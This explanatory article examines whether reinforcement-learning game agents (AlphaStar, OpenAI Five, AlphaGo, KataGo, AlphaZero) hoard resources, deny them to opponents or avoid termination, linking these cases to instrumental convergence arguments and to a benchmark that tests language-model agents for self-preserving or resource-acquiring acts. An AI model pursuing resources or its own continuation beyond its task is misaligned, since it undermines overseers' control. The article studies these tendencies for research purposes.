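# Resource hoarding, opponent denial and termination avoidance in game-playing and multi-agent reinforcement learning

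## What counts as hoarding, denial or termination avoidance in a trained agent?

Resource hoarding, opponent denial and termination avoidance are behaviours that software agents have learned in games. Some agents collect far more of a resource than the game seems to call for. Others keep tools, food or ground away from a rival, or drag out a game that they are about to lose. The agents learned these behaviours through reinforcement learning rather than being programmed with them. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards whatever raised the score. Most of the well-known cases date from 2013 to 2023, when researchers in the field mainly tested their methods in video games and small simulated worlds.

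The cases drew attention outside game research because of an argument in AI theory that a system with almost any goal would find resources and its own survival useful. An agent that piles up gold looks like a small instance of this, but whether it is one depends on what the observer measured and what they compared it with.

### How an agent learns from reward

At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, picks an action and gets a reward, which is a single number and very often zero. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, these days usually a neural network, and training consists of adjusting it. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come:

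G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the quicker route is slightly better. Discounting also shrinks penalties, which favours delaying them. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 due in 100 steps counts as only about 0.37 now.

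Play is divided into episodes, such as a match, a race or a life. An episode can end because of something that happens in the game, which is called termination, or because a time limit runs out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software library for such environments, explains why the difference matters. After termination the agent can get no more reward, so the algorithm sets the value of the future to zero. After a time limit, the algorithm estimates the reward the agent would have gone on to get and includes it. The paper's example is a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the agent loses nothing by crossing it at a speed certain to cause a crash a moment later. If the finish line is only a cut-off, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, and takes the last lap more gently.

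In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated one-legged hopper the remaining time as an input. The agent learned to hop forward efficiently, then recklessly throw itself into a fall at the very end to gain extra distance.

Designers also choose what to reward. An outcome reward depends only on the result, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It is hard to learn from, because a beginner may play thousands of games without an informative score, so designers often add a shaped reward for things that usually lead to winning, such as gold, levels or kills. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again instead of trying to win. One form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns every state s a "potential" Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)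 to the reward for a move from s to s′. The agent loses what it gained from a rise in potential when the potential falls again, so circling earns nothing. Many game agents had bonuses without this guarantee, so the first thing to check about any agent that collects gold is whether its designers rewarded it for doing so.

Multi-agent games differ in how the players' rewards are related. In a zero-sum game the rewards always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game everyone receives the same reward. Most games between these two are mixed-motive, meaning the players have some interests in common and some opposed, as when several of them fish the same pond. Agents for competitive games commonly learn by self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as interaction with copies or past versions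 of oneself. Such an agent therefore learns to build its economy against opponents that build much as it does, and human opponents may play quite differently.

### Three behaviours, each with a baseline

Resource hoarding means gathering or keeping more of a resource than the task needs. Whether an agent is hoarding therefore depends on how "needs" is defined, and there are several ways to define it.

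The easiest standard for judging hoarding is human practice. People use it when they remark on the number of workers built by AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. It is also the weakest standard, because good human players can be wrong about their own game and have limits of attention and hand speed that a program need not share. A better standard is the amount that the task requires under best play, but researchers can work that out only for small games. The best way to test what causes the behavior is to compare the agent with a control agent that gets the same training with one change, such as making the resource useless or removing the bonus for collecting it.

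Opponent denial is action that benefits an agent by keeping another agent away from a resource, tool or place. Counting hostile acts is not enough to identify it, because the definition depends on where the benefit comes from. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game that makes this source clear. Two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and either can fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a set time after two hits. Removing a player earns no points, so the only benefit is the apples that the absent player is not eating.

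The researchers measured aggression by dividing the number of beam shots by the time both players were in the game. Otherwise, an agent that kept removing its opponent would seem peaceful because it had nobody to shoot at. They then compared versions of the game in which apples grew back quickly or slowly and players were removed for a short or long time. The comparison is necessary because some shooting is random. Even late in training, the agents chose randomly among eight actions one time in ten, which is enough to fire the beam about once every 80 steps.

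Termination avoidance is action that postpones or prevents the end of an episode, or a loss, without improving the agent's position. The last condition is hard to judge because a defender who holds out until reinforcements arrive is playing well but may look like it is stalling. To tell the two apart, an observer needs the agent's chance of winning before and after the delay, or a control agent for which the ending carries no penalty. Reading the reward function also helps. Pardo and colleagues trained one agent, without a clock and with γ = 1, that learned to stay actively in place. The environment gave a bonus for every step the simulated body stayed alive, and the agent could collect it by standing still.

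### Why an agent gathers what nobody pays it for

A thing has instrumental value when it helps an agent earn reward but earns none itself. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Researchers still dispute how much this thesis predicts, despite formal theorems. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that agents will tend to pursue power has at least some truth but may be of limited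 use for predicting the behavior of an agent whose final goals are unknown.

Omohundro later summarized the point about resources in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if more resources help you to play better chess, you should try to get more of them. More resources can help on one turn of a game but not on the next.

In a 20-turn game, a worker costs 4 units and a soldier costs 1. Each worker brings in 1 unit per turn, starting the turn after it is bought. Workers do not fight, and the bigger army after turn 20 wins. A worker bought on turn *t* brings in 20 − *t* units by the end of the game. On turn 10 that is a profit of 6, before counting anything earned by reinvesting. The profit falls to 1 on turn 15 and zero on turn 16. From turn 17 onwards, every new worker makes the final army smaller.

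Suppose a player starts with 4 workers and no savings, puts all it can into workers up to some turn, and afterwards buys only soldiers:

| Last turn on which it buys workers | Workers at the end | Army after turn 20 |
|---|---|---|
| never | 4 | 80 |
| 10 | 35 | 350 |
| 15 | 106 | 531 |
| 16 | 132 | 531 |
| 17 | 165 | 498 |
| 19 | 258 | 261 |

The reward is for winning, not for having workers. An agent that learned this game well would still spend three quarters of it buying only workers, going from 4 to 106 before it bought a soldier, and then it would stop buying them. If the designer added a large enough bonus per worker, the agent would keep buying them until turn 19 and end up with half the army. The two agents might look identical up to turn 15, so the informative difference is when they stop buying workers.

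Worker counts can be misleading, as the rows for turns 15 and 16 show. One economy is about a quarter larger than the other, but the armies are equal, so a reward for winning gives an agent no reason to prefer either economy. Which one it ends up with could be an accident of training.

An agent can also accumulate a surplus because it loses nothing by doing so. Against a rival with 200 soldiers, an army of 531 was far more than the player needed, but the player could not have known that beforehand and would have gained nothing by holding back. Bostrom similarly describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If acquiring more resources had no downside, the agent could keep using them to check that there really are 32.

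Some surplus also results from missing information. Pardo and colleagues devised a game that gives a reward of 0 for waiting, 1 for jumping, and −1 for every step after the jump. The best play is to jump at the last moment. An agent that cannot observe the time left cannot learn this, and in any game longer than one step, the best it can do is never jump. In the worker game, an agent that could not tell turn 12 from turn 17 would be prone to keep buying workers too late. This would look like hoarding, but the cause would be a missing input. The agent would also buy late if turn 20 were only a time limit and the learning algorithm counted the income expected afterwards, because late workers would then be a sound investment.

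The incentive for denial is simplest in a zero-sum game where an agent's score is its own holdings minus its opponent's. If both sides hold 10 units, the score is 0. Gathering one more unit raises the agent's score to 11 − 10 = 1, and destroying one of the opponent's units also raises it to 10 − 9 = 1. A raid that uses up 2 of the agent's units but destroys 5 of the opponent's raises the score to 8 − 5 = 3, although the agent ends up with less than it began with. If the reward counted only the agent's own holdings, the same raid would be a loss of 2.

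If the worker game is scored by the difference between the two armies, denial stays worthwhile for longer than acquisition. On turn 17, building a new worker uses 4 units and returns 3. Killing one of the rival's workers on that turn reduces the rival's army by 3 units, so a raid is worthwhile if it uses fewer than 3.

Gathering a unit and destroying an opponent's unit are equally valuable when two players are scored by their margin, but this equality weakens in other settings. If only the win counts and one side leads by 531 to 200, gathering or destroying one more unit changes nothing. If three players are each scored by their own holdings minus the average of the other two, destroying one unit of a rival's gains the raider only half a point, and the bystander gains half a point too. In a mixed-motive game such as the apple game, a rival's loss has no value in itself. The only benefit of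 driving the rival off is what it leaves behind, minus the time spent shooting.

### Payoff, planning and disposition

Someone who sees an agent wall off a tool from its opponent may infer three separate things: that the behaviour increased the agent's reward, that the agent planned it, and that the agent now has a general tendency to wall off tools. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

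It is easiest to establish that a behaviour increased an agent's return. Sometimes arithmetic is enough, as with the workers. Otherwise, one compares the returns of agents that show the behaviour with those of agents that do not.

An agent plans when it predicts what will follow from an action and chooses the action for that reason. Many of the agents discussed here had no evident mechanism for this. Murphy distinguishes model-based methods, which learn how the environment responds and can use that knowledge to look ahead, from methods that learn values or policies directly from trial and error. A trial-and-error agent can pick up a habit whose benefit arrives hundreds of steps later, because episodes containing the habit tended to score better. Leibo and colleagues' apple-gathering agents learned this way, and each treated the other as part of the environment, without reasoning about what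 the other was learning. They still became highly aggressive where apples were scarce and removed agents stayed out for a long time, so denial can arise without any plan about the opponent. But learning by trial and error doesn't rule out planning, since a large network might carry out something like lookahead internally without a separate module for it. Better evidence comes from changing an action's consequences and checking whether the agent adjusts at once, before any retraining.

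A disposition is a lasting tendency, and removing the payoff tests for one. For example, a researcher could train an agent on the 20-turn game and then put it in a 5-turn game with a visible clock, where a worker bought on turn 1 only breaks even and any later one loses money. If the agent still buys workers on turns 2 and 3, the habit has persisted where it is no longer useful. If it buys soldiers from the start, it had learned when workers are profitable.

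Omohundro called the tendencies he predicted "drives", but Bostrom objected that the word suggests a psychological tug. He pointed out that filing tax returns serves many human aims, yet nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to file them. Similarly, an agent might gather gold in every game where gold helps without having a drive to gather it.

Researchers now also build this separation into their experiments with language models. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for models that work through a computer terminal, varies eight conditions across its tasks, including how useful the self-preserving or resource-acquiring act would be and whether the honest way of finishing the task is open or blocked. If a model acquires resources only when the honest way is blocked, the obstacle explains much of its behavior. There is much stronger evidence of a disposition if the model still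 acquires resources when the honest way is open and the extra resources are of little use.

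## Do strategy-game agents build larger economies than they need?

In January 2019 DeepMind presented AlphaStar, which had beaten two professional players at StarCraft II, a real-time war game. Each player starts with a small base and some workers, who gather minerals and gas to pay for more workers, buildings and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reports that agents favoured risky early attacks at the start of training. Later agents found other strategies, such as "gaining economic strength by over-extending a base with more workers", or sacrificing two Oracles, fast flying raiders, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

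So the same group of agents learned both to acquire more and to deny more. But "over-extending" measures the agents only against human custom.

### What AlphaStar's training rewarded

DeepMind first trained a neural network to imitate anonymised human games. With this training alone, the agent beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. Copies of the network then started a league, in which agents played one another for 14 days. DeepMind regularly froze an agent as a permanent opponent and branched off a new one that kept learning, so new agents had to beat old strategies as well as current ones. A single agent could play the equivalent of up to 200 years of games.

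AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018, according to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. Both sides played Protoss in every game, though TLO normally plays another of the game's three races. A week later, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest Protoss players, 5–0. In both matches, it could see everything its units saw without moving a camera around the map. MaNa later beat a prototype that had to move the camera and had trained for only seven days.

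To keep the league varied, DeepMind gave each agent its own objective, which could reward more than winning. One agent might have to beat a single rival, and another might have to beat many while building more of a particular unit. DeepMind's post mentions no bonus for building workers, but a bonus for a fighting unit could still change how many workers are worth building.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller account of the version that DeepMind finished later that year, which played all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. The agent's main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. A win after half an hour was therefore worth as much as a win after five minutes, so the agent had no reason to avoid investments just because they were slow.

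Other terms in the training pushed this version toward human play. The developers sampled a strategy from a human game and gave the agent extra reward for staying close to it. The strategy consisted of a build order for the first 20 units and buildings, and a record of which kinds of unit, building and upgrade appeared at any point in the game. Each part counted toward the reward in only a quarter of cases. Throughout, training also penalized the agent whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network.

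These terms made a large difference in a simplified test on one map. Agents that learned without any human data reached a rating of 149, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" bot scores 418. Starting from imitation raised the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty for deviating from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding the sampled human strategies raised it to 1,540.

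AlphaStar therefore did not learn its economy from wins and losses alone. However, the extra terms are unlikely to explain a surplus of workers, because they pulled the agent towards human play. The record of unit types also seems too coarse to matter here, since it shows whether workers were present but not how many there were. If AlphaStar built more workers than good human players do, something in the league games outweighed the pull towards human play.

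### How many workers a base can use

A standard base has eight patches of minerals, and only one worker can mine a patch at a time. While one worker digs, a second can carry its load home, so two workers per patch lose almost nothing. A third spends much of its time looking for a free patch. In a forum thread that the player SubtleArt opened on the subject, another player reported these measurements:

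| Workers on minerals | Minerals per minute | Added by each extra worker |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 248 | |
| 10 | 419 | 43 |
| 14 | 590 | 43 |
| 18 | 705 | 29 |
| 22 | 762 | 14 |

The minutes here are measured on the game's internal clock. According to Liquipedia's *Game Speed*, each lasts about 43 real seconds at the fastest setting, which competitive players use. A worker costs 50 minerals. Each of the first 14 workers therefore mines enough to recover that cost in about 50 real seconds, while each of the 19th to 22nd takes two and a half real minutes. Games in the later AlphaStar project lasted about ten minutes, so even a 22nd worker could recover its cost if the agent built it early.

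Advice on the right number of workers differs. Nebu's *Game Guide*, published by the game's maker, Blizzard, calls 16 to 24 mineral workers per base ideal, with another six on gas, and recommends producing workers constantly. *Maximising Income* (Clapton, Boulderstone and Meredith, 2011) compared how much different numbers of workers mined in one minute and found that income levelled off at about 24 workers. Subtracting the price of the workers lowered the best number to 19. That result depends on the one-minute period, because a worker that has not paid for itself after one minute may have done so after three.

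Most experienced players consider a base full at 16 mineral workers, the number the game displays over it. That number was partly a matter of taste. One player recalled that the test version showed 24 until players asked for the lower figure. Some strong players already went above 16, including the Protoss player and commentator RotterdaM, who sometimes used 18 in 2017. A base with 22 mineral workers has six more than the displayed number, three more than Clapton and colleagues' optimum, and two fewer than the top of Nebu's range.

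Extra workers mainly delay other purchases. The eight workers from the 17th to the 24th cost 400 minerals, the price of a new Protoss base. An 18-worker base mines that much in about 24 seconds of real time. Workers also count towards the player's unit limit, so late in a long game each extra worker takes the place of a soldier.

DeepMind's announcement does not give AlphaStar's worker counts, and the chart of unit production in Vinyals and colleagues' paper leaves workers out "for clarity". DeepMind did release the replays of all 11 games against TLO and MaNa, so the workers can be counted. People who watched the games said that AlphaStar built workers without pause until more would not have increased its mining, even when this delayed its first new base. If they were right, AlphaStar had around 24 mineral workers on its first base, which is well above the number professionals usually have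 but within the range that Blizzard's guide recommends.

### Insurance, preparation, unit control or error

Viewers most often explained the extra workers as insurance against raids, and the mining figures support this explanation. If a raid kills four of 14 workers, income falls 29%, from 590 to 419. If it kills four of 22, income falls only 7%, from 762 to 705, because the extra workers each add less income than the others.

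Agents in the league were likely to face raids, because some had learned to sacrifice Oracles to kill the opponent's workers. Two Oracles cost 300 minerals and 300 gas. If gas and minerals count equally, the pair would have to kill 12 workers to make up for its cost, and the first few kills against a crowded base would hardly reduce income. Nebu points out that raids also interrupt mining by making the surviving workers flee. Raiding and spare workers may have developed in response to each other. Training a league in which workers cannot be attacked would show whether the surplus disappears, but DeepMind did not report such an experiment.

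Extra workers also help a player prepare for a new base. On one base, 22 workers bring in 762 minerals per minute. If eight of them move to a second base as soon as it opens, the total rises by 21%, to about 920, without building another worker. An agent that built its surplus for this purpose should have the most workers per base just before a new base is finished, and have no surplus soon afterwards. Reports that AlphaStar delayed its first new base to keep building workers fit this explanation less well, though a player might accept a short delay to have a full workforce ready.

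Alternatively, the surplus may have made sense only for a player that could control its army as well as AlphaStar. Its agents were known for their handling of Stalkers, soldiers that can teleport a short distance. They could attack from several sides at once and pull damaged Stalkers out of danger faster and more precisely than any person. An agent that wins battles with a smaller army can build more workers, and raids on those workers are a relatively greater threat to it than direct battles. A human who built as many workers without matching that control would have a weak army.

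The later version of AlphaStar had to use a camera view and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. TLO, who by then was advising its developers, said that its control no longer felt superhuman. At least one viewer of its games still noticed too many workers, with Zerg as well as Protoss. That impression, which was not based on a count, suggests that superhuman control was not the whole reason for the extra workers.

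The surplus may also have been a mistake. Training on wins and losses removes a mistake more slowly the less it affects the result, and may never remove a minor one. In the 20-turn worker game of the previous section, two economies that differed by a quarter produced equal armies. If having, say, 18 or 24 workers makes similarly little difference in StarCraft II, chance or a habit common early in the league could decide how many the agents built. League opponents also came from the same imitation network, so they may have shared a weakness and never learned to exploit it.

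The AI researcher Vanessa Volz also pointed out in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* that the professionals had not met this style before and had trouble reacting to it. Over-production may therefore have won through surprise rather than better judgement, so the ten wins do not prove that the extra workers were the right choice. Surprise does not explain how the habit arose, however, because league agents had played many games against others with the same habit.

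Professionals' later play also provides some evidence. In GamesBeat's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the research, suggested that the extra workers might challenge the conventional wisdom among top players. TLO said that the agent had shown him strategies he had not thought of. But professionals do not seem to have adopted the idea of building extra workers. Players in the GSL, the leading Korean league, played about a thousand games between the demonstration and the end of 2020, and one close follower of the league could recall none in which a player had built surplus workers to guard against raids. Players did sometimes have too many workers for other reasons, such as being trapped on one base or preparing to move workers to a new one.

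Professionals earn their living by winning, so they would probably have copied AlphaStar's extra workers within two years if building them were an easy improvement. Their lack of interest is decent evidence that the extra workers do not help human players. It is weaker evidence about whether they helped AlphaStar, which fought differently and trained against opponents that raided differently.

### When the designer pays for gold

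OpenAI Five, another strategy-game agent from 2019, is a much poorer test of whether agents acquire resources without being rewarded for it, because OpenAI directly rewarded it for gaining gold, among other things. It played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes buy equipment with gold and fight to destroy a building at the centre of the other team's base. Vinyals and colleagues note that its designers relied on handcrafted rewards, and that it beat a professional team and 99.4% of its online opponents under simplified rules and with a limited choice of heroes.

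OpenAI Five received a reward bonus for collecting gold in Dota 2, but gold also helps a team win, so an agent rewarded only for winning would probably learn to collect it too. An observer therefore cannot tell how much of OpenAI Five's collecting came from the bonus and how much from gold's usefulness for winning. To find out whether it collected too much, researchers would have to train a second agent without the bonus and compare how the two divided their time between earning gold and fighting.

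Unspent gold would not be good evidence of hoarding either, because the agents did not choose their own purchases. Nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, told players in a question-and-answer session that a script decided when to buy consumable items. The team chose what the agents would buy after comparing win rates under different scripts. Another script moved items between a hero's active slots and its backpack. The agents had learned to do this about as well as the script, but the team removed the learned version before the match against the professional team OG because training had become unstable.

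The agents chose how to use the items the script bought, and they could be wasteful. Players asked why OpenAI Five sometimes put four wards in the same spot. A ward is an item that reveals the map around it, so three of the four added nothing. A member of the team suggested that the agents were emptying their item slots to make room for more valuable equipment. Similarly, nadipity said that heroes often used up an unwanted delivery at once, especially when their slots were full.

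If the theory is right, the agents threw away useful wards to free the slots they took up, whereas an agent that hoarded everything would have kept them. The team offered this only as a theory, but it would be easy to test by giving the heroes more slots. If the agents then spread their wards out or saved them for later, the shortage of space explains the waste. If they kept placing them in piles, they had probably never learned what wards are for.

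### What "more than needed" can mean when nobody knows the best play

No one can calculate the best number of workers to build in StarCraft II, where an agent faces about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and cannot see most of what its opponent is doing. Any claim that AlphaStar built too many must therefore rely on some other benchmark.

One proxy for how many workers an agent needs is the number that can usefully mine at its base. Beyond about 24, another worker adds nothing to mineral income. This limit is easy to measure and doesn't depend on opinions about strategy. But exceeding it doesn't prove that an agent has built too many workers, because a 25th may still be worth building as a replacement or as the first worker at the next base.

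The effect on winning is a better substitute. Researchers could limit an agent to 16 mineral workers per base and see whether it wins less often. They would have to retrain it under the limit, because the rest of AlphaStar's play had developed around a larger workforce, and suddenly losing a third of its workers might be enough to make it play badly. If the retrained agent won more often, the surplus was a mistake, and if it won equally often, the surplus was harmless and did not need a purpose to explain it. In the experiments they describe, Vinyals and colleagues varied the human data, the choice of opponents, the speed limit and the network design, but not the number of workers.

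Researchers could also use AlphaStar's value function to estimate how much the extra workers matter. This part of the system predicts the result of the game from the current position, and is used during training. Researchers could compare its predictions for the same position with 18 workers and with 22. A large difference would mean that the extra workers mattered by this estimate, which could be wrong in the same way as AlphaStar's play.

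Each of these comparisons applies to a particular set of opponents. DeepMind compares StarCraft to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy beats all the others, and the mining figures show how much the opponent can matter. Suppose a player with 18 workers buys four more for 200 minerals. If the opponent leaves them alone, the new workers add 57 minerals per game minute and pay for themselves in two and a half real minutes. If the opponent soon kills eight workers, the player has 14 left instead of 10, earns 171 more minerals per game minute than without the purchase, and recovers the price in about 50 real seconds. The player has to decide whether to buy the workers before knowing whether the opponent will attack them.

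## When do agents trained to win give up points or material?

A surplus is easier to see in Go than in StarCraft II, because a game of Go ends with a final score. Two players take turns placing stones, and each scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White, who moves second, gets a bonus called komi, usually 7.5 points, and the half point rules out draws. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by 50, so any margin above half a point is surplus.

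### AlphaGo's narrow wins

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human moves and then improved through self-play that rewarded only winning, whatever the margin. Irpan (2016) discussed the points that AlphaGo gave up during the match. How much they reduced its margins is unknown, because every game ended in resignation before the points were counted.

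In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, by half a point. It had held a significant lead for most of the game, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo AI narrowly beats the world's top human Go player* (2017). VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning rather than its margin, and so takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk".

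A half-point win is weak evidence on its own that an agent gave up points, since evenly matched players often finish close together. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, shows three games that AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, played against itself at different stages of training. After 3 hours it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 70 hours it no longer did so, and it played a balanced game that White won by half a point. But two equal copies would probably finish close together anyway.

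Michael Redmond, a professional Go player who reviewed AlphaGo's games against itself, often found the winning side ahead by 1.5 or 2.5 points about 20 moves before the end, but by only half a point at the finish. The moves that lost those points did not seem to make the win any safer, which doesn't quite match Hassabis's description. AlphaGo apparently gave up points sometimes in exchange for safety and sometimes because the points made no difference to its chance of winning.

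### When another point stops helping

AlphaGo Zero's reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose one move wins by half a point with probability 0.99, and another wins by 20 points with probability 0.95. The expected rewards are 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the agent should choose the first move, giving up 19.5 points of margin to raise its chance of winning by four percentage points. If the reward were the margin, and any loss were by half a point, the expected rewards would be 0.49 for the first move and about 19 for the second.

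Go players explained AlphaGo's choices with similar examples at the time. Irpan objected that these examples made it sound as if AlphaGo weighed the margin of victory and decided against a larger one. AlphaGo compared only the probabilities of winning, and points mattered only as far as they affected those probabilities.

An agent trained only to win has no reason to prefer a move that wins by 20 points over one that wins by less if both win with probability 0.99. *SAI* (2019), which describes a related Go program, notes that programs trained this way play imperfectly when the win rate is very high or very low, because the win rate no longer separates the best move from poorer ones. A program that is almost certain to lose therefore has no reason to reduce the margin of its loss.

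How soon this happens depends on how much of the game is left. For illustration, suppose that the final margin differs from the current lead by a random amount that follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15 points early in the game and 3 points late in it:

| Current lead | Early: chance of winning | Early: gain from one more point | Late: chance of winning | Late: gain from one more point |
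|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.7 percentage points | 50% | 13.1 percentage points |
| 10 | 75% | 2.1 | 99.96% | 0.03 |
| 20 | 91% | 1.0 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

A player who leads by 10 points early in a game still has good reason to want an eleventh, but late in the game another point barely raises the chance of winning, so the incentive to acquire more has saturated.

Real Go programs show the same pattern. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) reports that a move that loses one point may shift the win rate by 5% early in a game and by 50% late in a close one. In a game with a large handicap, the leader's advantage can shrink steadily while its win rate stays above 90%, until the lead is gone and the win rate drops suddenly.

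That collapse is a reason to keep some surplus. The win rate is only the program's estimate, and a half-point lead leaves no margin if that estimate is wrong. A player in the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* suggested choosing the larger margin whenever doing so barely lowered the estimated chance of winning, say by 0.01%, as a buffer against blind spots. An agent trained only on results would learn to keep such a buffer only against blind spots that had made it lose games in self-play.

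### Adding the margin to the reward

Rewarding the margin directly may discourage a program from giving up points, but it can also make the program gamble. Suppose a player can either win by half a point for certain or try something that wins by 40.5 points one time in five and otherwise loses by 5.5. The gamble has an expected margin of 3.7 points, so an agent that maximizes margin takes it and loses four games out of five. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) predicted weaker play for this reason.

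Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, to predict the score difference instead of the winner on a small 9×9 board. After 1.4 million games of self-play, it lost 14–1 to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper, despite holding a clear advantage in several of the games. In balanced positions it tried to widen the margin rather than settle for a narrow win, and lost by overreaching. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result.

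The program finished about 1,500 rating points below a version of SAI trained on wins, a gap at which it would win less than one game in 5,000. Some of the gap may come from poorer learning rather than overreaching, since score targets may make training less stable, and the researchers trained the program only once. The overreaching persisted even though the researchers selected for winning during training, replacing the old network with a new one only if the new one won at least 55% of 400 games between them.

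KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, combines the two goals. As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains, it keeps the reward of 1 or −1 for the result and adds a smaller term for the score:

score term = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network currently expects, and b is the width of the board. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent curve is steep in the middle and flattens on both sides, so large gains count for less per point than small ones. On a 19×19 board with c = 0.4, finishing 20 points above expectation adds about 0.21, while finishing 100 points above adds only 0.35. The term stays below 0.4, whereas the difference between winning and losing is 2, so risking a win for a very large margin is rarely worthwhile.

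KataGo resets x₀ before each search, so the steep part of the curve moves with the lead. Whether KataGo is ahead by 5 points or 50, one extra point near the expected margin is worth about 0.013, the same as two-thirds of a percentage point of winning probability. If x₀ stayed at zero, the incentive to gain points would fade as the lead grew, though more slowly than under a reward for winning alone. At a lead of 50, an extra point would be worth only an eighth as much.

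The score term can change a choice between moves. In the earlier example, if KataGo expects to win by 10 points, the 0.99 chance of a half-point win is worth about 0.86 in total, and the 0.95 chance of a 20-point win about 1.01. KataGo would choose the larger win, even if its probability were 0.89. At these weights, KataGo will accept some risk for a large gain, although people sometimes describe it as using margin only to break ties.

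Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, where the win rate is a poor guide. He did not measure in his paper how the term changed play, but players find that KataGo mostly avoids the slack endgame moves of AlphaGo and Leela Zero. KataGo was still strong with the term, winning 239 of 400 games with equal search against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero.

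Information about points is useful even to an agent whose only goal is to win. Separately from its score term, KataGo learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board, which helps it learn which parts of a position decided the game. When Wu removed these predictions in shorter training runs, KataGo's rating after about two days was 1,139 instead of 1,329.

### AlphaZero's sacrifices

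In chess, the obvious resource is material, meaning the pieces a player still has. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A player with less material can still win by checkmate.

AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it started from random play, given only the rules of each game. Each game had its own network, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's chess sacrifices were therefore not carried over from Go.

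In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report that the program won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. They write that AlphaZero seemed to value material less than is usual in modern chess, and would sacrifice pieces early for gains that came only much later.

When AlphaZero gave up material, it often gained mobility in return. Its pieces had more useful moves, and its opponent's had fewer. If available moves count as a resource, AlphaZero was acquiring that resource and denying it to its opponent even as it gave up pieces.

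AlphaZero sacrifices pieces even though its network's evaluations give them roughly the same relative values as people do. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from the difference in the number of each type of piece. The best-fitting weights settled near the conventional piece values after 128,000 of a million training steps.

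When broader concepts from Stockfish were added, material was the first to matter, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became useful predictors from about 32,000 steps. AlphaZero therefore learned the value of material before it learned the value of these other factors, much as AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones early in training.

A player can hold conventional piece values and still sacrifice often. Giving up a rook for a bishop loses about two pawns' worth of material, but the trade is good if better mobility and an exposed enemy king are worth three. AlphaZero may simply have judged more accurately when a sacrifice was worthwhile. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), in which four top grandmasters studied positions chosen to illustrate AlphaZero's concepts, still found that it put less emphasis on material than human players do. That finding is compatible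 with conventional piece values, because the values are averages over many positions and the grandmasters studied a selected few.

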